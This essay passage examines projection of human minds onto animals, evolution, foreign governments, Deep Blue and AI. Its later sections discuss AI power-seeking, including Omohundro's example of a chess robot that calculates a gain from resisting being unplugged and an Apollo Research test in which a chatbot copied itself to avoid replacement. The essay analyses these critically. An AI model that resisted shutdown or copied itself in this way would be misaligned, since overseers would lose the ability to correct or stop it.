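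In 2019 the psychologist Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported a version of this test with great apes. The apes first got to know a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Some found that it was opaque, and others found that they could see through it up close. All then watched a video in which a man went behind such a barrier while someone moved an object he had seen hidden. Only the apes that had learned the barrier was opaque looked towards the old hiding place, as if they expected him to search there.

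This result favours the view that apes have some understanding of what others see, because a rule based only on the man's visible behaviour would have made both groups look at the same place. The apes could still have learned something about the barrier and applied it to his line of sight without thinking of him as seeing anything. If they did understand what he could see, they were themselves using self-projection, which worked because the man's eyes are much like theirs.

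### What common ancestry adds

Povinelli and colleagues are right that similar behaviour alone doesn't guarantee similar causes, but chimpanzees and people also share an ancestor. Sober (2005), in *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology*, argues from this common descent, using a method biologists use to reconstruct family trees: they prefer the history that needs the fewest evolutionary changes. Suppose that people and chimpanzees inherited some behaviour from their common ancestor, and that a certain kind of thought produces it in people. If the same kind of thought produces it in chimpanzees, that thought could have evolved once, before the two lineages separated. If something else produces it in chimpanzees, at least one lineage must have kept the behaviour but changed its cause after the separation, so the humanlike explanation needs one fewer change.

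So Sober's method can favour the higher faculty where Morgan's canon favours the lower one. The argument depends on the assumption that such changes are rare. Povinelli and colleagues' explanation requires an extra change, but that change is not far-fetched, since the human brain has roughly tripled in size since the two lineages separated. *The Varieties of Parsimony in Psychology* (2016) adopts Sober's view that calling an explanation simpler amounts to saying it is more plausible given what else we know.

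If gorillas, orangutans and monkeys all produced the same behaviour in some simpler way, the human kind of thought would have evolved fairly recently. It would have evolved only once whether or not chimpanzees have it, either just before our lineage split from theirs or just after. Counting evolutionary changes would no longer favour either view, and researchers would have to study chimpanzees directly.

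With more distant species, common descent often gives no support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* mentions keas, large New Zealand parrots that use statistical reasoning to solve problems. The last common ancestor of parrots and people lived more than 300 million years ago and probably couldn't reason this way. If parrots and people acquired the ability separately, they may well reason in different ways. De Waal accepts the point, but in a passage quoted in *As Smart Emotional Apes We're Not Alone So Let's Get Over It* he warns that anthropodenial becomes more of a danger the closer a species is to us.

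De Waal has since gone further. He believes that every human emotion has a parallel in other animals, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Anthropomorphism Is Not a Scientific Sin*. His examples include a gorilla laughing when tickled and a vole comforting its distressed mate. The vole could be acting out of something like sympathy, or it could be grooming an animal that smells unusual. In experiments that de Waal and others reported in 2016, prairie voles groomed a familiar animal more after it had been stressed, but didn't do this for strangers. The extra grooming stopped when the researchers blocked receptors for the hormone oxytocin in a brain region that, in people, responds to seeing others in pain.

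A reaction to an odd smell wouldn't obviously depend on familiarity or on that part of the brain, so the experiment is better evidence for a shared mechanism than the grooming alone. It can't show whether the vole feels anything like sympathy, and it supports a parallel for only one emotion.

### An inflated picture of people

In most of these disputes, everyone assumes they know what people do and argues only about the animals. The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks this assumption is often the mistake. He coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging animals against an exaggerated idea of typical human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the same criticism to AI, where critics examine a system's failures closely but pay little attention to how researchers chose or scored the people it supposedly falls short of.

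Morgan's canon doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the animal. Suppose a researcher says that a chimpanzee merely learned a rule about faces, while a person asking for food reasons about who can see them. Under the canon, the researcher has to justify only the claim about the chimpanzee. Buckner prefers David Hume's principle that when people and animals do the same thing, any explanation of it should apply to both. Buckner and Povinelli would agree that people are unreliable about the causes of their own behaviour. Povinelli concludes that we should be slower to attribute human thoughts to animals, while Buckner's argument implies that we should also be slower to attribute them to people.

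Neither principle can replace giving people the same test as the animals, with the same scoring and no more instruction. If people pass and the animals fail, that is some evidence of a real difference. If people fail too, the test was holding the animals to a standard that people don't meet. If both succeed, researchers can change the cues to see whether they succeed for the same reason. Pfungst did something close to this when he took the horse's place in his laboratory. He asked people to think of a number, then tapped with his hand until he saw their heads move. He usually got the number right this way, without reading their thoughts.

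## Historical errors about evolution, foreign governments and a chess machine

Pfungst could test Hans again the next morning. It is much harder to test evolution, a foreign government or an opponent in the middle of a championship match, so mistakes about them can last longer and have worse consequences.

### Animals that limit their own numbers

Many animal populations stay well below the size at which they would run out of food. Male red grouse, for example, compete for territories before the breeding season, and those that fail to get one usually don't breed. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals like these hold down their own numbers for the good of the group. He thought gatherings, such as flocks of starlings at dusk, let animals gauge how crowded they are and breed less when there are too many.

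Wynne-Edwards compared the animals to fishing crews, who do better to agree on a limit because the fish run out if every boat catches as much as it can. He proposed that evolution had given birds the equivalent of such an agreement. Groups that bred without restraint would exhaust their food and die out, and restrained groups would take their place. Biologists call this group selection. Others paid less attention to the mechanism. According to Wikipedia's *Group selection*, the naturalist Konrad Lorenz wrote of behaviour "for the good of the species" without studying in the field whether it helped animals survive.

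If Wynne-Edwards was right, animals should produce fewer young than they could raise. The main objection is that animals without this restraint would outbreed the others in their group. Suppose that restrained pairs in a flock raise three chicks, unrestrained pairs raise four, and chicks grow up to breed as their parents did. If 1% of the flock is unrestrained, the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a third each generation, so unrestrained birds are the majority after 16 generations. Restraint can survive only if groups that overbreed die out faster than this. Lecture slides from the University of Utah give two reasons to doubt that they do. Groups often last for many generations, and migration between them reduces the differences that selection between groups depends on.

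Field experiments gave the objection some support. The ornithologist David Lack had argued that birds lay about as many eggs as will give them the most surviving young, so a small clutch can be in the parents' own interest. In the 1960s Christopher Perrins added chicks to swifts' nests to make broods of four, which are very rare in nature, and fewer chicks survived than in broods of three. Later experiments on other species fit Lack's argument less well, because many birds could raise more chicks than they normally hatched. Individual selection can explain this too if raising a large brood exhausts the parents and leaves them with fewer young in later years.

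### Wade's flour beetles

In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade reported an experiment in which he imposed group selection on red flour beetles, which eat one another's eggs and young. Each treatment had 48 populations. He started every population with 16 adults, waited 37 days for a new generation, and counted the adults. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from the groups with the fewest adults, and in another from the groups with the most. In a control treatment every group founded one successor, so there was selection within groups but none between them.

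In the control, the average population fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in nine rounds. The two selected treatments diverged from the control within three or four rounds, and at times differed from it by more than 200%. Wade looked for the causes and found that the treatments differed in how often the beetles ate each other, their fecundity, their body weight and how long the young took to develop.

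Yudkowsky retold this experiment in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007) as the real answer to Wynne-Edwards. By his account, the beetles selected for low numbers ate other beetles' eggs and larvae, especially the female larvae, rather than restraining their own breeding. In a later essay he explained why biologists hadn't expected this. People who wonder how a population could stay small first think of solutions a decent person would accept, such as everybody having fewer children. Natural selection has no such preferences. In *Humans in Funny Suits* he calls it a "Real Alien" because it builds complex machinery without emotions.

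Wade's results support part of this. He selected for low numbers, so any trait that lowered them could be favoured, including one that nobody would call restraint. But cannibalism was only one of the four traits he listed, and he said that together they explained only part of the difference. Another was fecundity, so some beetles may have laid fewer eggs, although a female could have selfish reasons to lay fewer if her neighbours were going to eat the eggs. Wade's summary also doesn't mention a preference for eating females.

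Yudkowsky's version also leaves out Wade's argument that group selection can be powerful. A beetle that eats its rivals' young benefits itself, so in the low-number treatment selection between groups and selection within them could push in the same direction. Wade's evidence came from the high-number treatment, where they pushed in opposite directions and the populations still stayed far larger than the control. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* recounts that his student Charles Goodnight later reviewed the laboratory experiments and concluded that group selection had been effective in every one. That source favours group selection, but the Utah slides, which are sceptical about its importance in nature, also say that it was stronger in flour beetles than the models predict.

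Yudkowsky credits biology's recovery to "crushing experimental evidence backed up by clear math", but the mathematics deserves more of the credit than Wade's beetle experiment, because most biologists had given up Wynne-Edwards's theory about a decade before the experiment. It is also a little unfair to call the theory just projection, because Wynne-Edwards proposed a mechanism that could work and overestimated how often the conditions for it occur. The human analogy probably made restraint seem the natural outcome, so he and his readers asked too few questions about the mechanism.

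### Missiles in Cuba

Intelligence analysts call projection "mirror-imaging". In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a veteran of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described it as filling gaps in one's knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in its position. He thought analysts sometimes couldn't avoid this, because they may have nothing else to go on, but that nobody should put much confidence in the result.

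Soviet shipments of military supplies to Cuba rose steeply in the summer of 1962. On 19 September, the American intelligence agencies issued an estimate judging that the Soviet Union was strengthening Cuba's defences to protect Fidel Castro's government, and that it was unlikely to install missiles that could strike the United States. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites there.

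Sherman Kent ran the office that wrote the estimate. His defence of it, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), was originally secret and explained how the analysts had reached their conclusion. They had no direct evidence of missiles. They knew that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and that a missile base in Cuba would have broken sharply with that record. They also knew how angry Americans were about Castro, assumed that Moscow knew it too, and concluded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not take such a risk.

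Only part of this was projection. The Soviet record was evidence about the Soviet Union, so relying on it wasn't mirror-imaging, just as it wasn't projection to expect Ines's robot to clear the next mug after ten minutes. But the analysts did project when they assumed Moscow understood the mood in America. They understood it because they lived there, and they didn't check whether it was as obvious from Moscow. The students made a similar mistake when they let their own knowledge of Tom's evening affect how they thought his friend would hear the message.

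Kent argued that the analysts had misread Khrushchev because Khrushchev made a mistake, not because they lacked imagination, and that no method can predict when an opponent is about to make a disastrous mistake. The Soviet Union had to withdraw the missiles within weeks, so the analysts had been right about how the United States would react, and Kent thought this partly vindicated them.

His defence is partly right. If a well-informed leader would refuse a gamble nine times out of ten, an analyst is right to call it unlikely, even if the leader then takes it. But the analysts had to predict what Khrushchev would do, so they needed to know his beliefs, including any mistaken ones. Heuer likewise says that an analyst must understand foreign leaders' misperceptions as well as their values.

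*The Perils of Analysis* (Smith, 2007), a later article in the CIA's own journal, is harder on Kent. Smith says the analysts in effect modeled a Soviet leader as a Western one who spoke Russian. Kent had speculated that Khrushchev thought America had gone soft, but Smith cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who found that Khrushchev considered it aggressive and feared it would invade Cuba. Khrushchev expected that once the missiles were working, the United States would not dare to attack. If so, the American hostility that should have deterred him was one of his reasons for acting. The gamble was also less clearly a mistake than Kent thought. Khrushchev lost the missiles, but he got a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American missiles from Turkey.

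The assumption mattered because the other evidence was thin. The CIA's inspector general later found that eight of more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba over six months could relate to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have alarmed the analysts, and all of those arrived after the estimate. Suppose two independent reports were each three times as likely if there were missiles as if there were none. Together they would raise an initial 5% probability of missiles to 32%, and an initial 20% probability to 69%. Kent believed the late reports justified softening the estimate but not reversing it, and he was right if the initial probability was low enough.

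Smith recommends that analysts write down their assumptions and test them, since knowing about mirror-imaging did not protect Kent from it. Kent already considered seeing the world through the other man's eyes the first rule of his trade. But he was scathing about an intelligence service that had tried to do this by setting up an imitation Kremlin staff, which included several former Communists. The staff no longer projected their own outlook onto Soviet leaders, but they projected that of a generic Communist, which was also wrong. They soon produced faultless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which Kent thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered for a moment.

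### India's nuclear tests

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons for the first time since 1974, and the United States had no warning. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just come to power, had endorsed nuclear weapons in its election platform. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out what had gone wrong.

Jeremiah's report was classified, but he described its conclusions at a news conference, and the CIA (1998) published the transcript. He said that intelligence officers and policymakers had both assumed the BJP "would behave as we behave". Western politicians often drop their promises once they are in office and see how complicated things are, so Americans expected the BJP to do the same. They also couldn't see why India would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. They gave too little thought to how the BJP saw India's security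 and national pride. The BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days, so the party also had a reason to hurry.

This is a clearer case of projection than Cuba, because the BJP had publicly said what it wanted and Americans discounted it by analogy with their own politics. But Jeremiah gave other reasons for the failure. Few people in the Indian government knew about the tests. American officials had confronted India over earlier preparations in the mid-1990s, which probably taught the Indians what to hide. The new government had also indicated that it would set up a national security council before deciding anything. And there had been activity at the test site throughout the decade, so more of it in May 1998 was only weak evidence that India was about to test.

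When asked how much of it was an American failure and how much an Indian success, Jeremiah said "About equal". The Federation of American Scientists (1998) put more weight on the failure of judgement. It argued that even if the satellites showed nothing unusual, analysts should have seen that a test had become much more likely and that India would probably hide the preparations. That seems right, since seeing no preparations is poor evidence against a test when the other side is known to be hiding them.

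Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts, including Indians, whenever a country went through a major change such as the BJP's election. He also wanted people whose job was to argue for a different conclusion from the same evidence. He admitted that some analysts would say they had already done that and still reached the answer they had been giving for a decade.

### Deep Blue's two strange moves

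In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against Deep Blue, an IBM machine that could evaluate about 200 million positions a second. He won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last.

According to a popular story, Kasparov lost the match because of a software fault. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was already losing when it made a rook move that did no good, and it resigned soon afterwards. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver suggested that Kasparov couldn't explain the move and concluded that the machine must have seen further ahead than he could. Boyd quotes Silver as writing that Kasparov decided the odd play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". On this account, Kasparov's confidence never recovered.

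The fault is well documented. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, described it in a book ten years before Silver's. The forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes the passages. Hsu wrote that Deep Blue had selected a different rook move, that the same fault had lost it a pawn in a training match, and that a colleague fixed it that night. Hyatt, a chess programmer in the thread, at first called the claim of a random move nonsense. He accepted it after seeing the quotations, but still dismissed the supposed effect on Kasparov as speculation.

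That effect has much less support. The idea came from Murray Campbell, another of the designers, whom Silver had interviewed. In the radio programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), Campbell said he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up trying to work out the logic of the move. He called his explanation of Kasparov's later play a theory, and said that only Kasparov could confirm it. Kasparov told the programme through an aide that the idea was ridiculous. In his 2017 book, as summarised in *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), he says he dismissed the move as the sort of thing computers do when they are losing.

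Pride could lead Kasparov to deny having been fooled. But two computer scientists, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), reported soon after the match in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the machine's play in the first game was just what he had expected, and they don't mention the rook move. Later retellings made the story neater. Finley, writing when Silver's book came out, attached the fault to a move that a grandmaster had praised as "incredibly refined", and TIME placed the fault among the events of the second game. The refined move was played in the second game, but it had nothing to do with the fault.

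That move is a much better example of misreading a machine. Deep Blue could have moved its queen forward to win material, as Kasparov expected a computer to do. Instead, after calculating for a long time, it moved a bishop, which left Kasparov with no counterplay. He saw "a very human sense of danger" in the move and soon suggested that a human player might have intervened.

Deep Blue could have chosen the bishop move without sensing danger or getting help from a hidden grandmaster. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that when it searched further ahead, it found that winning the material would give Kasparov too much in return. The machine's log, which Hyatt posted, shows its score for the queen move dropping from 55 to 32 as the search went deeper, on a scale where a pawn is worth about 100. It then found the bishop move, which scored 37. Hyatt's own program, running on later hardware, made the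 same switch within seconds.

Kasparov's mistake about the bishop move then seems to have lost him half a point. He resigned in a position he could have drawn by checking the king forever. He told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that he would have tried the drawing line against a person, but he was sure the machine couldn't have missed it. Deep Blue had missed it, because the draw lay a few moves beyond its search.

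Kasparov was still projecting when he credited Deep Blue with never making a human kind of error, because he relied on a human idea of ability. A person who can find the bishop move can usually see a draw by repeated checks, so he treated the first as evidence of the second, much as people who saw ChatGPT solve a hard mathematics problem expected it to solve the easy ones. Kasparov's aide described his bafflement to Foo by asking how anything could play like God and then like an idiot in the same game. For Deep Blue, a position's difficulty depended largely on how many moves ahead the answer lay.

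Kasparov's long experience of computers didn't help him. As he explained in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he had beaten an earlier Deep Blue the year before by working out its priorities and giving it nothing definite to calculate. He came to the rematch understanding the old machine well. When the new one played differently, the explanation could be a better computer or a hidden human being, and he took the second possibility seriously.

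### What changed people's minds

Naturalists had watched birds for generations, the analysts had over a thousand reports from Cuba, and Kasparov had played Deep Blue and its predecessors for years. More evidence of the same kind would have helped them little. A flock of starlings looks the same whether the birds are counting each other or keeping warm. Kent remarked that the reports from Cuba contained something to support or destroy almost any hypothesis. Each additional strong move by Deep Blue would have made Kasparov more convinced that it couldn't overlook a draw.

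Observations that didn't depend on reading a mind helped. The experiments with Perrins's extra chicks and Wade's beetles tested what selection would produce. The photographs of Cuba showed missile sites, whatever Khrushchev was thinking, and Deep Blue's log recorded the scores that led it to the bishop move. In India's case, the observation was the nuclear test itself, which came too late to serve as a warning.

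Evidence of this kind can correct a prediction without changing the assumption behind it. After the photographs, Kent knew that the missiles were there, but he still pictured a sensible Soviet leader who had made a mistake. Kasparov told Doggers that IBM had never properly explained the bishop move, and that calling a line "too dangerous" was a human judgement. He had a point about the explanation. Even the designers couldn't fully explain the machine's choices, since a single move could involve searching some 20 billion positions, of which they saw only one line, as they told Scientific American in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*.

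### The trouble with famous failures

These cases are famous because somebody was badly wrong, which makes them a poor guide to how often projection fails. Kent said his office had been right in hundreds of estimates, many of which must have relied on the same assumption that foreign leaders are sane, well informed and attached to their country's interests. Nobody investigates the estimates that turn out right. If an office makes a hundred predictions at 95% confidence and that confidence is exactly right, about five will still fail. An investigator who studies only those five will find a foolish-looking assumption behind each.

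Knowing the outcome also makes the clues easier to find. Jeremiah had ten analysts spend about five days reviewing the Indian evidence, whereas one analyst had regularly been assigned to the subject before the tests. He said that reviews like his make problems look more obvious than they were. The eight reports from Cuba also stand out because readers now know which ones to look for.

Successes can mislead as well. On 10 August 1962, CIA director John McCone told officials that he expected the Soviet Union to put offensive missiles in Cuba, and he kept to this view despite Kent's objections. He may have understood Khrushchev better, but Smith mentions a scholarly study that found no general lesson in his being right. To draw one, a researcher would need McCone's other predictions, including any false alarms.

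A fairer test would take many predictions recorded before anyone knew the results, identify those that relied on an analogy with the predictor's own side, and compare how often each kind came true. The historical cases can't provide that comparison. They are better evidence of how the errors happen, but even there the Deep Blue story is a reason for caution, because its most widespread version had the least support.

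## The case that human analogies mislead about advanced AI

Yudkowsky told the story of the flour beetles as a warning about AI. He thinks people who try to predict an advanced AI system make the same mistake as biologists who put themselves in evolution's place and asked what they would do. He made the argument in a short journal paper, Yudkowsky (2006), and in a chapter drafted the same year for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He returned to it in *Humans in Funny Suits*, whose title is science-fiction fans' term for aliens who think like modern English speakers, whatever their shape.

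### From genes to empathy

The argument begins with sexual reproduction. If a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes to work, and half the population has each gene, independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 will have all ten. Natural selection can't favour machinery that almost nobody has, so complex machinery can spread only as the genes it depends on become nearly universal. If 99% of people had each gene, about 90% would have all ten. People can still differ in simpler ways, as one robin may have smoother feathers than another although both have wings. Yudkowsky infers that people share the same basic mental equipment. He cites research that found that people in every known culture have the same emotions, including anger, disgust and joy, and show them with the same facial expressions.

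Our ancestors had to predict only minds that worked much like their own, so Yudkowsky thinks they evolved to do it by imitating those minds. A person who imagines being angry can predict an angry man because both of their brains can produce anger. An artificial mind may lack that capacity. Someone who tries to predict it by imitation will still get an answer that feels as convincing as usual, because imitation includes no check that the two minds match.

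The gene argument is reasonable for machinery that is both complex and inherited. The claim about imitation is more doubtful, since it assumes the simulation account of how people read minds, which Saxe and others dispute. But the case against human analogies doesn't depend much on that claim. If people use a theory of minds instead, they learned the theory from people, and it could fail just as badly on a different kind of mind.

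Yudkowsky also cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil. Participants firmly believed that God could be in several places at once, yet they retold stories about God as though he were in one place and did one thing at a time. Other participants made a similar mistake, to a lesser degree, about Uncomp, a fictional superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. So people can hold a correct belief about a nonhuman mind and fail to use it. The stories may have encouraged the mistake, because a story has to present events one after another. The experiment tested assumptions about attention and location rather than motives, and people may be more careful about motives.

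The last step concerns the range of possible minds, which Yudkowsky pictures as a huge map with all human beings in a tiny circle in one corner. He concludes that this range "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". That would follow if developers picked points on the map at random, but they don't, and today's language models learn from human text. In the calculation about Ines's robot, s was the probability that the robot was of her kind. The size of the map is a reason to start with a low s, and facts about how developers built a system can then raise it. In another essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky warns against saying that all minds do something or that no minds do. His argument therefore shows that a prediction based on empathy alone is unsupported, though it may still be true.

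### Why the mistake is hard to notice

Yudkowsky points out that "a powerful being got angry" is a far more complicated explanation of lightning than the equations of electromagnetism, because a being that gets angry needs something like a brain. The explanation seems simpler only because listeners use their own brains to imagine the anger. "The AI will resent us" seems simple for the same reason.

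People can also defend a human assumption by moving it to an earlier step in the argument. Yudkowsky's example is the old magazine covers on which giant insects carry off women in torn dresses. If told that a giant insect would prefer other giant insects, the artist might answer that advanced aliens would discover how pleasant soft skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. But an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. People have many chances to move an assumption in this way during long arguments about what an AI system would eventually decide to want.

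The economist Robin Hanson commented under *Humans in Funny Suits* that a general warning of this kind is almost useless, because people can respond only by becoming less certain. He considered a warning that people judge badly when drunk much better, because they can then be less certain when drunk and more certain when sober. Hanson wanted to know in which situations, or about which features, people are most likely to assume that aliens are like them.

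Yudkowsky's first premise suggests that people should be most suspicious of a forecast when it depends on a trait that all humans share. People know that some acquaintances are shy and others aren't, so they are unlikely to assume that every mind is shy. But they have probably never met anyone who couldn't get bored or feel wronged, so they don't think of boredom and grievance as things a mind might lack. The 2006 draft adds that many biases get worse under time pressure or when information is sparse, which fits what Epley and colleagues found with hurried students. The experiments with Gemini suggest taking extra care with any system that has a warm manner.

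### Resentment and conscience

Some people predict that AI systems will turn on humanity because we made them work without pay. This would support Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that advanced AI could kill everyone, but he and Nate Soares reject the prediction in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Exploited people want revenge because human brains have circuitry for fairness and vengefulness. A machine could be highly intelligent without that circuitry.

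The same reasoning counts against the more comforting forecast that any machine clever enough to carry out monstrous orders would refuse them. Someone who makes this forecast may be projecting her own reasons for refusing onto the machine. *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* compares this to expecting a ghost in the machine to read over its program and hand it back. A conscience depends on human mental machinery as much as a grudge does, so anyone who dismisses the grudge as anthropomorphic should not count on the conscience either, unless she has evidence about the particular system.

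Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that an AI will behave like a stereotypical machine. In 1989 Kasparov called the idea that a computer would ever be world champion ridiculous, partly because he thought intelligence required intuition and imagination. Deep Blue later beat him without either. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same mistake in a story about an AI that wipes out humanity while blindly following an order, never realising that nobody wanted this. A system that was good at predicting the world would know what people had meant, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

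### Whether the fear is also a projection

Several scientists think people who fear AI are the ones projecting human psychology onto it. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that stories of AI catastrophe project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and says that intelligence doesn't supply the goal. In his account, some humans want to rule the world because of how natural selection shaped our species.

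The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made a similar case in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. Male elephants often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate, while females live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Zador and LeCun take this and similar observations as signs that the urge to dominate depends more on testosterone than on intelligence. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

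This criticism applies to anyone who expects a clever machine to want power because clever people often do. But Pinker also suggests that AI might develop "along female lines", solving problems without any wish to dominate. He may have meant this mainly as a jibe, but it also attributes a human temperament to AI.

*The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) argues that the takeover story is popular because people find a mixture of mind and matter frightening and mistake their own fright for a threat from the machine. The article acknowledges that this doesn't prove the fear unfounded, since people can fear something for a bad reason even when there is also a good one.

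### Power as a means to other goals

The main reply to Pinker is that having goals gives an AI reason to seek power, even if it has no human drives. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), on the website Self-Aware Systems, he imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has a similar list of things that would help with almost any goal, including better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

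To see how this works, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if somebody unplugs it. It could try to block the socket, which would take up time worth 5 games and would have a 10% chance of working. The expected gain from trying is:

0.1 × 1,000 − 5 = 95 games

So the robot tries, although the calculation includes no fear of death or pleasure in power. Omohundro's argument is compatible with Pinker's view that intelligence doesn't supply goals. The main question is whether power is useful for so many goals that a capable system would seek it whatever its goal.

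A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew this reply. That is slightly unfair, because his 2015 essay does consider a system that pursues one goal, such as commandeering energy, at the expense of human safety. He answered that engineers would build in safeguards and would have plenty of time to do so, since AI progress was "hype-defyingly slow". His claim about slow progress has aged badly, but his point about safeguards is compatible with Omohundro's argument that safe systems need careful design.

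### What the derivation assumes

Small changes to the chess robot can reverse the result. If it cares only about its current game, it has no reason to resist being unplugged afterwards. A robot that values obedience as much as winning 100 games won't resist for an expected gain of 95. But a more capable robot with the same values might have a 20% chance of success, which would raise its expected gain to 195 games, so it would resist. A safeguard that works on a weak system can therefore fail on a stronger one with the same goals.

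The robot also has to know about the socket and consider doing something about it. Deep Blue always played to win, but it only compared chess moves, so it could never have worked out that a power cut would make it lose the match. A system can be very good at pursuing a goal in one setting without protecting itself outside it.

The derivation's most basic assumption is that the system's choices fit the pursuit of a lasting goal. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that the AI systems of its day were classical algorithms and therefore not goal-seeking. That inference is hasty, because Dennett's chess computer also ran an algorithm, and its opponent still did best to treat it as trying to win. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI safety, objects more convincingly that the rational agent of economic theory began as an idealised human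 being, so assuming that every capable system will resemble this agent is itself anthropomorphic. Animals are single actors that had to survive to reproduce, but engineers can organise AI systems in other ways. The rational-agent model may still fit a machine, but somebody has to check that it does.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a human counterexample in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). A person asked to fetch a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating the world's resources or making sure that nobody can stop her. This counts against the view that such behaviour follows from intelligence alone. But people who fetch coffee also have many other aims, get tired, care what others think and have little chance of seizing the world's resources. Mitchell's example shows that having a goal isn't enough to make someone seek power, but we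 can't tell by looking at people whether an AI system would have similar restraints.

### A chatbot that copied itself

Quanta Magazine also describes a case in which people confused the two arguments. In a July 2025 lecture, the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that learned it would be replaced and copied itself to another server. He concluded that such systems "want to survive like we do". Transcripts of a test of this kind by Apollo Research show that the testers had told the chatbot to promote renewable energy by any means, and that nothing else mattered. They then showed it an email which said that the company had abandoned that aim and was therefore shutting the chatbot down, and which also spelled out how the chatbot might copy itself.

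When a chatbot copies itself, that is very weak evidence of a humanlike wish to live. A chatbot that wanted to survive would probably copy itself, but so would one that was only following its instructions, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. To tell these apart, testers could give a chatbot a goal that its own shutdown would advance. If it still tried to survive, that goal couldn't be the reason.

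The test is better evidence for Omohundro's argument. The chatbot's instructions concerned renewable energy, and it had to connect that aim with staying in operation. This answers the objection from Quanta Magazine's writer that a human told the chatbot to care about being shut down. Hinton made much the same argument as Omohundro when he told the magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve its goals. But the instructions were so forceful and the email so helpful that we can learn little from the test about how often a chatbot would make the connection unaided.

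The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo disagrees with Hinton more fundamentally. He told Quanta Magazine that a system cares about its survival only if it has something like a living body, which falls apart unless the system keeps maintaining it. A language model's words have no effect on whether the model continues to exist. The blog post *Lemoine Syndrome* similarly dismisses the worry that AI will "want" to avoid being unplugged, on the grounds that AI doesn't feel, want or fear. Both may be right about feelings. But the chess robot doesn't need to care about anything in this sense to make its calculation, any more than Deep Blue had to care about chess to win.

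### Humans as evidence about how minds acquire values

The AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. In 2022 they argued that their colleagues were paying too little attention to human beings. Theorists had asked how to make an idealised mathematical agent value something simple, such as diamonds. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so some process must lead a mind to value them. Humans are the one observed case of general intelligence acquiring values, and Turner and Pope expected the first general AI to form its values in a way closer to human learning than to the mathematical ideal.

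This differs from the empathy that Yudkowsky criticises. Someone using empathy might say that an AI system will love its makers because children love their parents. Turner and Pope would ask what in a child's experience and brain produces the attachment, and whether anything in the system's training has the same effect. Mariscal's rule for extraterrestrial life likewise depends on explaining a trait before generalising from it.

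One objection to comparing AI systems with people is that evolution gave brains equipment that an AI system won't have. Turner and Pope reply that evolution gave people a way of learning values rather than the values themselves, which each person forms during her lifetime. But that learning may depend on innate rewards that evolution adjusted over millions of years, such as whatever makes a baby's smile pleasant. A system that learned in the same way from different rewards could end up with very different values. People also learn to get on with others who are about as powerful as they are, and somebody who could always win disputes by force might never have learned to care about anyone else.

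Turner and Pope compare their approach to building aeroplanes. Engineers studied birds and then built flying machines without repeating bird evolution. This is a good answer to the claim that only evolution can produce empathy. But engineers could work out how a wing produces lift, and nobody has a comparably detailed account of how a brain comes to value other people. Human beings prove that general intelligence and concern for others can go together, but without such an account, developers can't learn from the human example which ingredients an AI system would need.

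### The anthropomorphic AI dilemma

Another argument, known as the anthropomorphic AI dilemma, is that an AI system as capable as a person would cause problems whether or not it worked like one. In this sense, a system works like a person if it shares whatever produces human abilities, even if it doesn't age or lose its temper.

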